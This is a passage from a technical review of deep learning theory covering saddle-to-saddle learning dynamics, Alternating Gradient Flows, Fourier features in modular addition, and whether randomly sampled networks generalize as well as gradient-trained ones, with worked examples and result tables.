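The ansatz can fail in nonlinear networks. The function ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) needs only two hidden neurons, one for each input, and WᵀW is then the identity matrix. If the inputs are equally likely to fall in each quadrant of the plane, the AGOP has 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/4 elsewhere, because both neurons are active together a quarter of the time. No power of this matrix is proportional to the identity, so the ansatz fails. Adding a third neuron with incoming weights (1, 1) and an outgoing weight of zero doesn't change the function, but WᵀW then has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. This is proportional to the AGOP, so the ansatz holds even though the added neuron has no effect on the output.

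More recently, in *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, Kumar (2026) examined whether alignment depends on a falling loss, using Muon, an optimizer for weight matrices. The exact version of Muon's update sets every nonzero singular value of the gradient to 1, so the step size does not shrink as the gradient does. Near a minimum, the weights keep moving and the loss oscillates from one step to the next. Kumar trained student networks to match a teacher in 33 configurations that varied in size and nonlinearity. In all of them, during thousands of steps of oscillation, the leading AGOP directions either were already aligned with the directions the teacher used or continued to align with them. In some runs, the average loss stayed flat or rose during this period.

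The new directions were useful for prediction. For the six clearest ReLU configurations, Kumar kept only the leading AGOP directions of the hidden weights and refitted the output layer, which reduced the loss by a factor of about 5 to 11. Kumar also proved that, for an infinitely wide ReLU network, the AGOP can identify the teacher's directions exactly while the loss is still within 1 percent of its initial value. In deep networks, the plateau appeared when all layers after the first were frozen, and it was sensitive to momentum and to the approximate updates that Muon uses in practice. These experiments compare the AGOP with the teacher, so they do not test the ansatz directly. In some of them, the AGOP aligned with the teacher without a matching concentration of the weights.

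### Different networks that satisfy the same conditions

The Features at Convergence Theorem holds wherever the gradient of the objective is zero. In the example f(x) = awx, this happens at a = w = √0.9, where the network has learned, and also at a = w = 0, where it has learned nothing and outputs 0 for every input. At the second point, both sides of the theorem's equation are zero. Since the theorem holds at both points, it cannot explain why training reaches one and not the other. The two RFMs trained on modular addition are a similar case, since they learned different features from the same data and both generalized perfectly.

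Matching the target's AGOP does not guarantee a good fit either. Tansley and colleagues note that adding a large constant to a function ruins its predictions but leaves its gradients, and so its AGOP, unchanged. A function can also fit the target closely and have a very different AGOP. Let the target be 0.1 cos(100x₁) + x₂, with x₁ spread evenly between −π and π. The function x₂ is always within 0.1 of the target. But the cosine term is so steep that the target's AGOP is about 50 in the x₁ direction and 1 in the x₂ direction, while the AGOP of x₂ is 0 and 1 in those directions.

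Even an exact fit with the right AGOP leaves the hidden features undetermined. The function 3x₁ can come from two ReLU neurons that both lie along x₁:

3x₁ = 3 ReLU(x₁) − 3 ReLU(−x₁)

Since u·x = ReLU(u·x) − ReLU(−u·x) for any vector u, a network of four neurons pointing along (1.5, 1), (1.5, −1) and their opposites can compute the same function. All four neurons respond to x₂, but these responses cancel. The AGOP depends only on the function, so it is the same for both networks.

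*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that when the target depends on a single direction, every exact fit has the same average gradient outer product (AGOP) over the whole input distribution, including fits whose neurons point in other directions. If SGD still aligns individual neurons with the target direction, the alignment must come from the training dynamics, which depend on the initial weights.

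## Learning one feature at a time from small initial weights

The bias may also come from the order in which a network learns features. A network that starts from very small weights tends to learn the feature that reduces the loss fastest, then the next one, and so on. Once the network fits the training data, the gradient vanishes and learning stops, so the weights for the remaining features stay near zero. On this account, trained networks are simple because training reaches simple functions before complex ones.

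### Growth in a two-layer linear network

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), worked out the order in which linear networks learn features. For a two-layer network with several outputs and whitened inputs, the matrix of correlations between the inputs and the target outputs splits into modes. Each mode pairs an input direction with an output direction, and its strength s, a singular value of the matrix, measures how strongly the two vary together.

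Suppose each mode has its own path through the network, with incoming weight b and outgoing weight a. The network has then learned the mode to strength u = ab, and the remaining error is s − ab. Gradient flow gives

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

By the product rule, u changes at the rate (a² + b²)(s − u). If a and b start equal, they stay equal, so a² + b² = 2u and

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Growth is slow at first because the rate is proportional to u. It then accelerates and levels off at s. Starting from u₀, the mode reaches half its final strength at time ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s).

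With u₀ = 0.001, modes of strength 3 and 1 develop as follows:

| Time | Learned strength, s = 3 | Learned strength, s = 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 5.00 |
| 1.33 | 1.50 | 0.014 | 1.61 |
| 2.10 | 2.97 | 0.063 | 0.44 |
| 3.45 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 5.75 | 3.00 | 0.99 | 0.00005 |

By the time the network has learned 99 percent of the strong mode, it has learned only 6 percent of the weak one. The weak mode takes 2.6 times as long to reach its halfway point. If u₀ is one millionth, the ratio of the two halfway times is 2.8, and it approaches 3 as u₀ shrinks further, because the logarithms become nearly equal and only the factor 1/s differs.

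A linear model with one layer would follow du/dt = s − u instead, and both modes would reach their halfway points at time 0.69. The second layer makes the modes emerge one after another, because each layer's weight speeds up the growth of the other. Their order also depends on the labels, whereas in lazy training it depends only on the eigenvalues of a kernel fixed in advance.

If the weights start small enough, they do not have to be aligned with the modes at the start, because silent alignment happens before the modes are learned. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) describes the limit where the initial scale ρ goes to zero. In this limit, a mode of strength s switches on at time 1/(2s), measured in units of log(1/ρ). Modes of strength 3 and 1 therefore switch on at times 1/6 and 1/2, which differ by exactly a factor of three.

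Between these times, the network computes only the modes it has learned so far. Its weights are near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions. The time spent near each saddle grows with log(1/ρ), but the time taken to move to the next one does not. This alternation of long plateaus and sharp drops in the loss is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

If the targets contain only one mode, the network stops after learning it, and its weight matrices together have rank one. The same process could explain why gradient descent tends toward low-rank solutions in matrix completion even when the norms grow. According to Simon and colleagues, greater depth, noisier batches and an explicit penalty on the weights strengthen the preference for low rank. Researchers have suggested that this preference helps generalization by separating signal from noise, which works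 if the signal lies in the strong modes.

### Alternating Gradient Flows

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) extended this picture to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. It divides the neurons into active ones and dormant ones, whose weights are still close to zero. Dormant neurons contribute almost nothing to the output, so the remaining error r(x) depends only on the active neurons.

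The utility of a dormant neuron is the average over the data of its output times the remaining error:

U(θ) = average of f(x; θ) r(x)

Here f(x; θ) is the neuron's contribution to the output and θ contains its incoming and outgoing weights. Utility is high when the neuron's output resembles what the active neurons have not yet explained. For a neuron of size ‖θ‖, gradient flow is approximately:

- The direction of θ turns uphill on the utility at a rate proportional to ‖θ‖^(κ−2).
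- The size ‖θ‖ grows at the rate κ‖θ‖^(κ−1) U, with U evaluated at the neuron's direction.

κ is the number of weights multiplied together in the neuron's output when the weights are small. It is 2 for a linear neuron, which multiplies the weighted sum of its inputs by an outgoing weight, and 3 for a neuron that squares the weighted sum first.

With κ = 2 and a size of 0.001, the direction turns at a rate of order 1, but the size grows at a rate of order 0.001. The neuron can therefore turn to its preferred direction long before it is large enough to change the output.

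The jump time is when a dormant neuron first reaches a size of about 1 and becomes active. Integrating the growth equation shows that by then the integral of κU over time, where U is the neuron's utility, must reach ln(1/‖θ₀‖) for κ = 2 and 1/‖θ₀‖ − 1 for κ = 3. Here θ₀ is the neuron's starting point. For a starting size of 0.001, the thresholds are 6.9 and 999.

Alternating Gradient Flows (AGF) turns these approximations into an algorithm:

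1. Start with every neuron dormant. Each one turns independently to increase its utility, while the algorithm tracks how much utility it has accumulated. The loss stays constant.
2. When a neuron reaches its threshold, move it to the active set.
3. Let the active neurons minimize the loss together until they converge. The loss drops.
4. Compute the new error, which gives the remaining dormant neurons a new utility, and return to the first phase. They continue from the sizes and directions they had already reached.

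The algorithm ends when no dormant neurons remain or the weights reach a local minimum. An active neuron can shrink back toward zero and become dormant again, so the set of features does not always grow.

The two-weight product model, with wᵢ = uᵢvᵢ and the single example x = (1, 2), y = 5, illustrates the algorithm. Each weight counts as a neuron, and its maximum utility is half the size of the loss gradient with respect to wᵢ. The gradients start at −5 and −10, so the maximum utilities are 2.5 and 5. The second weight becomes active first because its maximum utility is larger. Minimizing the loss takes it to 2.5, which fits the example exactly. With no error left, the first weight has no utility and stays dormant. The result is (0, 2.5), the solution that the potential Q_α also selects as the initial scale goes to zero.

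For these models, known as diagonal linear networks, Kunin and colleagues proved that AGF and gradient flow pass through the same sequence of saddles at the same times in the limit of vanishing initial weights. For fully connected linear networks, they conjectured a formula for the loss levels and jump times, and the formula closely matched their simulations. It is not known whether AGF and gradient flow converge to each other in general.

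*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) proves that the whole sequence also occurs in ReLU networks whose training inputs are mutually orthogonal, with the rank rising by one at each saddle. For networks with Gaussian inputs, *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* shows how to predict from the data the order in which features are learned. If the target has a quadratic component, the relevant directions are eigenvectors of the average of y xxᵀ, and the network learns each one after a time proportional to 1/λ, where λ is that direction's eigenvalue.

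### Fourier features in modular addition

Modular addition is addition on a clock. If the clock has p = 20 hours, then 15 + 9 = 4. Researchers found that trained networks represent numbers as positions on a circle and add them by rotation, using Fourier features, which are cosine waves of particular frequencies. Others have found similar features in large language models that do arithmetic.

Kunin and colleagues used AGF to predict the order in which these features appear. They started with a template, a list of p values, and represented the number a by shifting the template a places. The network receives the shifted templates for a and b and must output the template shifted by a + b. Every template is a sum of cosine waves of different frequencies, and the Fourier coefficient at each frequency gives the size of that wave. The template therefore determines how much each frequency contributes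 to the loss.

Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of both inputs and squares it. If its weights are waves of frequency ω, the square contains the product

2 cos(ωa) cos(ωb) = cos(ω(a + b)) + cos(ω(a − b))

The network needs the first term on the right. The second term cancels when several neurons have the same frequency but suitably different phases. Six neurons are enough to produce one frequency correctly.

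A dormant neuron's utility is a sum over frequencies. Each term multiplies the neuron's three sets of weights at that frequency, and its largest possible value is proportional to the cube of the template's coefficient. Because the weights are multiplied, a neuron gets more utility from concentrating on a single frequency. If it divided its squared weights equally between two equally strong frequencies, each term would have (1/√2)³, or 35 percent, of its full value, and the total would be 71 percent of what a single frequency could give. Kunin and colleagues proved that utility has no local maxima except at the frequency with the largest coefficient. Once a group of neurons has fitted that frequency, its term disappears from the utility, and the dormant neurons' weights shift toward the frequency with the next largest coefficient.

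They tested this with p = 20, 18 hidden neurons and a template made of three waves:

| Frequency | Coefficient | Predicted loss after learning it | Relative waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.56 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.31 | 8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 64 |

The loss starts at 6.56. The waiting times come from lower bounds for neurons that start at the same size and align immediately. Halving the coefficient cuts the maximum utility to one eighth, so the minimum wait is eight times as long.

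Under gradient descent, the network learned the three frequencies in the predicted order, and a numerical run of AGF from the same initial weights closely matched the growth of each one. By the end of training, the neurons had separated into groups by frequency, with different phases within each group.

The experiment tests the order of learning but not generalization, because the training set contained all 400 pairs of numbers. The prediction also depends on unequal coefficients. In the more common version of the task, each number is encoded as a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. All nonzero frequencies then have coefficients of the same size, so the initial weights must determine which is learned first. The analysis also assumes that a whole group of neurons becomes active at once. Recursive feature machines learn periodic features too, so learning them does not require this sequence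 of saddles.

Researchers have also explained Fourier features through margin maximization, deriving them as properties of the maximum-margin classifier that long training with logistic loss favors. This argument describes only the end state, so it does not give the order in which the network learns the frequencies, the length of the plateaus or the loss at each one. It also does not apply to Kunin and colleagues' experiment, which used squared loss, so the weights stop growing when the outputs match their targets. However, the margin theorems do not require small initial weights.

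### Few neurons, kernels or attention heads

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain why successive saddles correspond to more complex functions. They measure a function's complexity by the smallest number of units an architecture needs to compute it. The units are neurons in a fully connected network, kernels in a convolutional network, and attention heads in a transformer. For linear networks this measure is the rank, and for ReLU networks it corresponds to the number of kinks in the function.

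Suppose a network with one neuron has reached its lowest possible loss, and we add a second neuron with all its weights at zero. The output stays the same and the gradient is still zero, so the narrow network's solution is also a stationary point of the wider network. This point is usually a saddle if two neurons can fit the data better than one.

Certain sets of weights connect these saddles. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one. In a ReLU network, neurons with proportional weights behave similarly. If the weights are close to a set with one more effective unit when they leave a saddle, gradient descent follows that set toward a solution that uses the extra unit. That solution is the next saddle, unless it fits the data.

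Zhang and colleagues identify two reasons why the weights leave along such a path. In linear networks, the reason is the structure of the data, since all the neurons grow fastest along the strongest mode. When the weights along that mode reach about 1, those along the next mode are of order ε^(1−s₂/s₁), where ε is the initial scale and s₁ and s₂ are the strengths of the two modes. Modes of similar strength therefore grow almost together. With ε = 0.001, the weights along the second mode are about 0.01 for strengths 3 and 1, but about 0.5 for strengths 3 and 2.7.

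When a neuron's output is quadratic in its incoming weights, one neuron can get far ahead of the others because of its initial weights, even if they are all learning the same thing. In AGF, this is the case κ = 3, where doubling a neuron's initial size from 0.001 to 0.002 cuts its threshold from 999 to 499, so with equal utility it becomes active in half the time. With κ = 2, the same doubling lowers the threshold only from 6.9 to 6.2. The initialization-driven process produces sparse weights, with a few large neurons and the rest near zero, whereas the data-driven process produces low-rank weights.

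This distinction led to predictions that Zhang and colleagues checked in simulations of fully connected linear networks and linear self-attention, a simplified form of the attention used in transformers:

| Change | Fully connected linear network | Linear self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| More neurons or heads | Little effect | Shorter plateaus |
| Modes made equally strong | Only the initial plateau remains | Plateaus shorten but remain |

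Adding heads shortens the plateaus because the largest initial sizes are closer together when there are more heads. Self-attention belongs to the quadratic case because each head multiplies its key and query weights together before applying an outgoing weight.

Small initial weights are not strictly necessary for learning one feature at a time. Zhang and colleagues initialized a linear network with large low-rank weights plus a small perturbation, so it started near a set of weights with few effective units but away from any saddle. The loss fell quickly at first, then showed the usual plateaus and drops.

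Networks also do not always keep a small number of effective units as they train. A tanh network is almost linear near zero, so its weights first become rank one. But rank-one weights do not generally make a tanh network act like a single neuron, and gradient descent does not keep them rank one. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect that tanh networks do not generally move from saddle to saddle.

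The number of units needed to represent a function can greatly understate the resources needed to learn it. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, studied sparse parity with k relevant inputs out of D. Once a network has identified the relevant inputs, it needs only on the order of k neurons to compute the label. But to detect those inputs from gradients with a fixed level of error, it needs an effective width (a measure of how varied the neurons' responses are) that grows roughly as D^(k−1). With k = 3, doubling the number of inputs roughly quadruples the required effective width. More precise gradients reduce this requirement.

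### Smooth loss curves and ordinary initial weights

Loss curves in practice often fall smoothly, without visible steps. Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that AGF may apply only in some regimes, but they also point to work suggesting that a smooth curve can be the sum of many small transitions. This is plausible because, under the growth equation, modes with similar strengths grow at overlapping times. A smooth overall loss therefore cannot show whether such transitions occurred. A test would have to track individual features and check whether they appear in the predicted order.

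Ordinary initial weights are a harder case because they are not close to zero. Zhang and colleagues found that increasing the initial scale gradually shortened the plateaus, although at intermediate scales the network still learned solutions of roughly increasing complexity. Dormant neurons also no longer grow independently, because the network's output is substantial from the start and they affect one another through it.

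Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization*, proved that a network with one hidden layer can still learn in stages. Their inputs are Gaussian, and the target is a sum of r identical functions, each applied to a different direction, with all the directions at right angles. The loss splits into parts by polynomial degree. The network learns them in this order:

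1. At a time of order 1/r, it fits the average of the target.
2. At a time of order 1, it fits the quadratic part, which identifies the subspace containing the r directions but not the directions themselves.
3. At a time of order r, it fits the higher-degree parts, and neurons align with the individual directions.

These times leave out logarithmic factors. With r = 20, the last stage is on the order of 20 times as long as the second.

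The mechanism differs from the one for small weights. After the first stage, the sum of the squared weights is nearly fixed, so some weights can grow only if others shrink. Weight first moves from irrelevant directions into the relevant subspace, then from poorly aligned neurons to well-aligned ones.

The proof uses slightly modified gradient flow with weight decay, so it does not isolate implicit bias. It also requires at least d³ neurons for d inputs, which is a million when d is 100. Zhou and colleagues saw the same stages with ordinary gradient descent in a network with 100 inputs, 250 neurons and 50,000 training examples, which suggests that the required width is an artifact of the proof.

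SGD noise appears to matter less. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, found that it does not fundamentally change the sequence of learning in deep linear networks. The noise along each mode peaks before the network fully learns that mode.

Changing the optimizer can change the order in which features are learned. Sharpness-aware minimization is a variant of gradient descent that favors weights whose neighbors also have low loss. *Minor First, Major Last* (2026) shows that in some deep linear models it can amplify weak features before strong ones, an order that ordinary gradient descent does not produce. Learning features in sequence therefore does not always mean learning the strongest first. The effect does not come from saddles or vanishing initial weights. Even under ordinary gradient descent,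 the feature learned first may be a shortcut.

### Deep ReLU networks

Most results on the full sequence cover networks with one hidden layer. *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026) notes that even for deep linear networks, a leading analysis proved only the escape from the first saddle and proposed the rest.

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) studied the same first escape. When all the weights are small, their overall direction settles before their size grows much, as it does for a single neuron in AGF. The weights then grow rapidly along an escape direction. Bantzis and colleagues proved that in the fastest escape direction, later layers are close to rank one. In layer ℓ, the ratio of the second singular value to the first is at most of order ℓ^(−1/4).

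This guarantee is weak at ordinary depths. In layer ℓ, the singular values other than the largest account for at most 8c/(√ℓ − c) of the sum of squared singular values, where c depends on the data and the escape speed. If c is 1, this bound is below 100% only beyond layer 81. Experiments show a much stronger effect. In a six-layer network trained on MNIST, one singular value came to dominate in every layer after the first escape, most clearly in layers four to six. A second large singular value appeared toward the end of training.

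The early layers can have rank greater than one. Bantzis and colleagues placed eight points evenly around a circle, with targets alternating between 1 and −1. In a three-layer network, the fastest escape direction with rank-one weights has speed 0.414, but a direction with a rank-two first layer has speed 0.5. In their experiments, wider networks were more likely to find the faster direction.

Bantzis and colleagues propose bottleneck rank as the right measure for deep ReLU networks. A function's bottleneck rank is the smallest number of intermediate values through which a network could pass all the information it needs to compute the function. For example, a complicated function of x₁ + x₂ has bottleneck rank one, because the network can compute the sum first and discard everything else. They conjecture that this rank rises from one saddle to the next and that training stops at the lowest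 rank that fits the data. They have not proved that the later layers stay close to rank one until the second saddle. Plateaus were more distinct with six layers than with four, so a clear sequence may require depth as well as small initial weights.

### When early alignment prevents a fit

Learning features one at a time can also stop too soon. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, proved that a ReLU network of any width can fail to fit just three training points if its initial weights are too small.

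Two ReLU neurons with constant terms can exactly fit the inputs −0.9, 0 and 0.9 with targets 1, 0.1 and 1, which form a V. But while the weights are small, the neurons with positive outgoing weights all turn toward the average of the inputs, weighted by their targets. The two outer inputs cancel in this average, so it points along the constant term. The neurons are then active on all three inputs, where they behave like a single linear neuron, and training ends at the best straight-line fit, a constant output of 0.7.

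The remaining errors are 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3. A new neuron active only on an outer point could reduce them, but none is available. The neurons with positive outgoing weights are active on every point, and across all the points the errors cancel for any linear function. A neuron with a negative outgoing weight would have to lower the middle output without lowering the outer ones too much. Any ReLU neuron active on the middle point is also active on at least one outer point, so adding a small neuron with a negative outgoing weight never reduces the loss. Outgoing weights cannot change sign under Boursier and Flammarion's initialization, so the network remains stuck.

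The failure occurs for any initial scale below a threshold that does not depend on the number of neurons, so it persists even with infinitely many neurons and unlimited training time. Theorems that guarantee a fit for infinitely wide networks do not apply to this example because they assume a smooth nonlinearity or infinitely many data points.

The alignment that causes the failure also makes the network sparse by gathering its neurons into a few directions. Boursier and Flammarion suggest that an intermediate initial scale might keep some of this benefit while leaving the neurons varied enough to fit the data. Guess and Check cannot get stuck in this way, because it draws each set of weights independently of the last.

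## Does random sampling generalize as well as gradient descent?

Gradient descent may only be a fast way to find weights that Guess and Check would reach eventually. If so, networks that fit the training data by chance should do as well on new data as trained ones. Researchers have tested this in small networks and reached conflicting conclusions.

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) test the volume hypothesis, which holds that, for a given architecture and task, the weights that generalize well have a much larger volume than those that do not. The volume of a set of weights is its probability under the posterior. The posterior is a chosen probability distribution over weights, called the prior, restricted to the weights that fit the training data and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The paper notes that the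 hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that Guess and Check generalizes well, because Guess and Check returns a random draw from the posterior.

The hypothesis can be true even if gradient descent does better. If random fits were right on 90 percent of new inputs and networks trained by gradient descent on 99 percent, most of the volume would generalize well, but the trained networks would still make only a tenth as many errors.

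Some researchers use the same name for the claim that gradient descent tends to end in large basins, where a basin is the region of low training loss around an individual solution. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko distinguish the two claims in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), because the largest basin need not represent most of the volume. Suppose one basin of volume 100 generalizes badly and 1,000 basins of volume 1 generalize well. A random draw would land in a good basin 91 percent of the time, even though the largest basin is bad.

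### Parity, and a problem with the initial weights

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, trained an image classifier with 11 gradient-based methods and two others. Every method generalized far better than a linear model. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tried several optimizers that use no gradients, including Guess and Check. Among networks with similar training loss, Guess and Check and SGD had similar test accuracy. Chiang and colleagues concluded that generalization does not depend strongly on the optimizer.

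Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result largely to the initial weights. They used LeNet, an early convolutional network, to distinguish handwritten 0s from 7s with 16 training images. For each method and initialization, they collected 2,000 networks that classified all 16 correctly. When they drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, SGD averaged 83.6 percent test accuracy and Guess and Check 82.8 percent. With standard initial weights, which are smaller in layers with more inputs, SGD reached 96.3 percent. Guess and Check stayed about the same because the scale of the weights doesn't affect which class these networks choose.

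Large initial weights make SGD almost stop soon after it fits the data, often with a decision boundary close to the training images. This happens because the weights produce large outputs, and examples with large correct outputs contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

The comparison at equal training loss had another problem, which is that a ReLU classifier can lower its loss by scaling up its weights. To correct for this, Chiang and colleagues first divided each output by the product of the layers' Euclidean norms. This penalizes wide layers even when they do not amplify their input. For example, a layer that passes 100 values through unchanged has a norm of 10. Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest slope of the output on the training and test images. Among networks of equal loss, Guess and Check appeared to improve with width under the first measure but to get worse under the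 second. Peleg and Hein therefore based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs no such correction.

By that standard, widening a fully connected network, LeNet or a small ResNet improved SGD but made little difference to Guess and Check. The probability that random weights fit the data stayed the same as width increased. Greater depth usually hurt both methods, which Peleg and Hein attribute to the architecture, at least for such small training sets. They also started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found, which already classified every training image correctly, and further training still improved test accuracy in almost all cases.

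Random sampling still did much better than guessing. On the 0s and 7s, its error rate was 17.2 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing and 3.7 percent for well-initialized SGD. The architecture can therefore account for much of why the networks generalize, but the optimizer still greatly affects the error rate.

These experiments used at most 32 training images because Guess and Check quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows. A function that assigns two labels at random has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of fitting 32 examples. For 600 examples in ten classes, the chance is one in 10⁶⁰⁰. The odds for real networks may not be exactly these, but larger tests require another method.

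### Counting networks that are too rare to find

Physicists use the Wang–Landau algorithm to count states of a system that ordinary random sampling almost never reaches. For a network whose weights can only be −1 or +1, the quantity to estimate is g(A, Q), the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. The algorithm starts with g = 1 for every pair of accuracies and takes a random walk through weight space:

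1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new accuracies.
2. Accept the change with probability g(old)/g(new), or always accept it if this ratio is at least 1. Otherwise, keep the old weights.
3. Multiply g for the current pair by a factor f, initially about 2.718, and record a visit to that pair.
4. When the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, replace f with its square root, reset the visit counts and continue.

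Suppose one pair of accuracies has a million times as many weight settings as another. A random walk that accepted every change would spend a million times as long at the first pair. The Wang–Landau walk raises g wherever it spends time, which makes it less likely to return there. Once it visits both pairs equally often, the ratio of their g values estimates the ratio of the counts. The final steps use values of f very close to 1 to refine the estimates.

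Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied this approach to a small fully connected network and a spiral-shaped dataset. Most of the volume with zero training error had very high test accuracy, which rose with depth. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, used a version based on molecular dynamics, in which the weights move like particles. In many of their classification and regression tasks, typical networks with low training loss did at least as well as those trained by SGD. Yang and colleagues call this a high-entropy advantage, where entropy is the logarithm of volume. The advantage faded in wider networks, including one with a width of 1,000.

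Pakman and colleagues proposed that the amount of training data explains the conflict between these findings and those of Peleg and Hein. They tested this on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with all ten classes and 30, 300 or 600 training images. Their base network has one convolutional layer, a hidden layer of 64 neurons and about 76,000 weights. They also tested a deeper network with an extra convolutional layer and a wider one with twice as many hidden neurons. For random sampling, they report the test accuracy at which the number of exact fits peaks. The number falls so steeply on either side that a randomly chosen fit would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to the peak.

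With 30 MNIST images, random sampling of the base network reached 28.5 percent test accuracy, compared with 58.7 percent for gradient descent on the full training set. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0 and 88.5 percent. The gap therefore fell from 30.2 to 13.5 points. The table gives the advantage of full-batch gradient descent in percentage points for every network:

| Dataset and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
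|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

In every row, the gap was smaller at 600 images than at 30, but it never closed. For the deeper network on MNIST, it grew between 300 and 600 images. With small batches instead of the full training set, it grew slightly over the same interval in three of the six rows. Some of this may be noise, since the accuracy of trained networks varied by several points between runs.

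On MNIST, the gap in error rates between random sampling and gradient descent shrank in percentage points as the number of images grew, mainly because both methods made fewer errors. But the ratio of their errors rose. The base network made 1.7 times as many errors under random sampling as under gradient descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the same ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4, so the gap narrowed by both measures.

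Dataset size alone may not explain the earlier conflict either. The MNIST experiment of Yang and colleagues used only 250 training images, fewer than Pakman and colleagues' larger sets, and their spiral task used 40 points. But their MNIST network had only 362 weights, or about 0.7 images per weight, compared with 0.008 for Pakman and colleagues' base network with 600 images. The number of examples per weight, or some other difference between the experiments, may matter more.

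The binary weights are a further limitation. They make counting possible but remove the differences in weight size that strongly affect ordinary training. Pakman and colleagues trained the networks with a method designed for binary weights, so the comparison does not directly measure the bias of SGD in standard networks. The counting is also slow. The longest run took 645 hours, even though the walks covered only the highest training accuracies and a limited range of test accuracies.

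### Width and depth in matrix factorization

Experiments have produced conflicting results about the effect of width. Peleg and Hein found that width had little effect on random sampling, while Pakman and colleagues found that greater width raised its accuracy by 0.8 to 2.4 points in five of six comparisons. Alexander and colleagues studied the question mathematically in matrix factorization, which extends the earlier matrix-completion model by allowing the training data to be any linear measurements of an unknown low-rank matrix, not just some of its entries. The test loss measures the error in the parts of the matrix that the measurements do not determine.

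Their first theorem covers factorizations with any fixed number of layers. The network may be linear or have an antisymmetric nonlinearity between layers, meaning σ(−z) = −σ(z), as for tanh. Each weight is drawn independently from a distribution symmetric around zero, with the usual scaling for width. Guess and Check accepts the first network whose training loss is below a fixed threshold. As the width k grows, its probability of achieving any given test loss approaches that of a single random draw that ignores the training data. For Gaussian weights, the two probabilities differ by at most order 1/√k.

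A 2 × 2 example shows why width hurts generalization under random sampling. A linear network with one hidden neuron can only produce rank-one matrices, so three entries determine the fourth. If the top row is (1, 2) and the bottom-left entry is 3, the bottom-right entry must be 6. With k hidden neurons, each entry is a sum of k products of random weights. By the central limit theorem, the entries approach independent Gaussian variables as k grows, so in the limit, fitting three of them provides no information about the fourth.

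An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent avoids this problem in two-layer linear networks that start from very small random weights. The theorem assumes that the measurements approximately preserve the size of every low-rank matrix, so two different low-rank matrices cannot produce nearly the same measurements. Under these conditions, the probability that gradient descent reaches a low test loss approaches 1 as the width grows. Together, the theorems prove that Guess and Check can generalize worse than gradient descent. Alexander and colleagues believe this is the first such proof.

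The result does not carry over directly to image classification. Each column of the matrix is the network's output for an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the inputs are all at right angles to each other. An infinitely wide random network gives unrelated outputs for such inputs if its nonlinearity is antisymmetric. But the network gives similar outputs for similar images, so the training labels still provide information about new images. This is how the infinite-width Gaussian process of Mingard and colleagues could achieve a low error on MNIST.

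Increasing depth has the opposite effect. Alexander and colleagues' second theorem assumes a linear network, a true matrix of rank one and norm one, and measurements that approximately preserve the size of matrices of rank up to two. The prior is Gaussian, with the weights rescaled so that the product of all the layers has norm one. If Guess and Check requires a training loss below ε, then for a network of depth d, its test loss is below a constant times ε, except with a probability of order 1/d. In the limit of infinite depth, it generalizes perfectly as ε goes to zero.

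This happens because a product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one. If each layer made the strongest direction 1.5 times stronger relative to the second strongest, ten layers would make it about 58 times stronger. Since nearly all deep random networks produce nearly rank-one matrices, those that match the measurements must also be close to the true matrix. This bias suits the task because the theorem assumes that the true matrix has rank one.

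Alexander and colleagues confirmed both trends by reconstructing 5 × 5 rank-one matrices from 15 measurements. With linear and tanh networks, gradient descent generalized well at every width and depth tested, while Guess and Check got worse with width and better with depth. The theorems contain unspecified constants, so they do not establish how wide or deep a network must be for their results to hold. The first theorem also keeps the training-loss threshold fixed as width grows, so it does not rule out that Guess and Check could generalize well with a stricter threshold at each width.

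### Enough data to leave only one function

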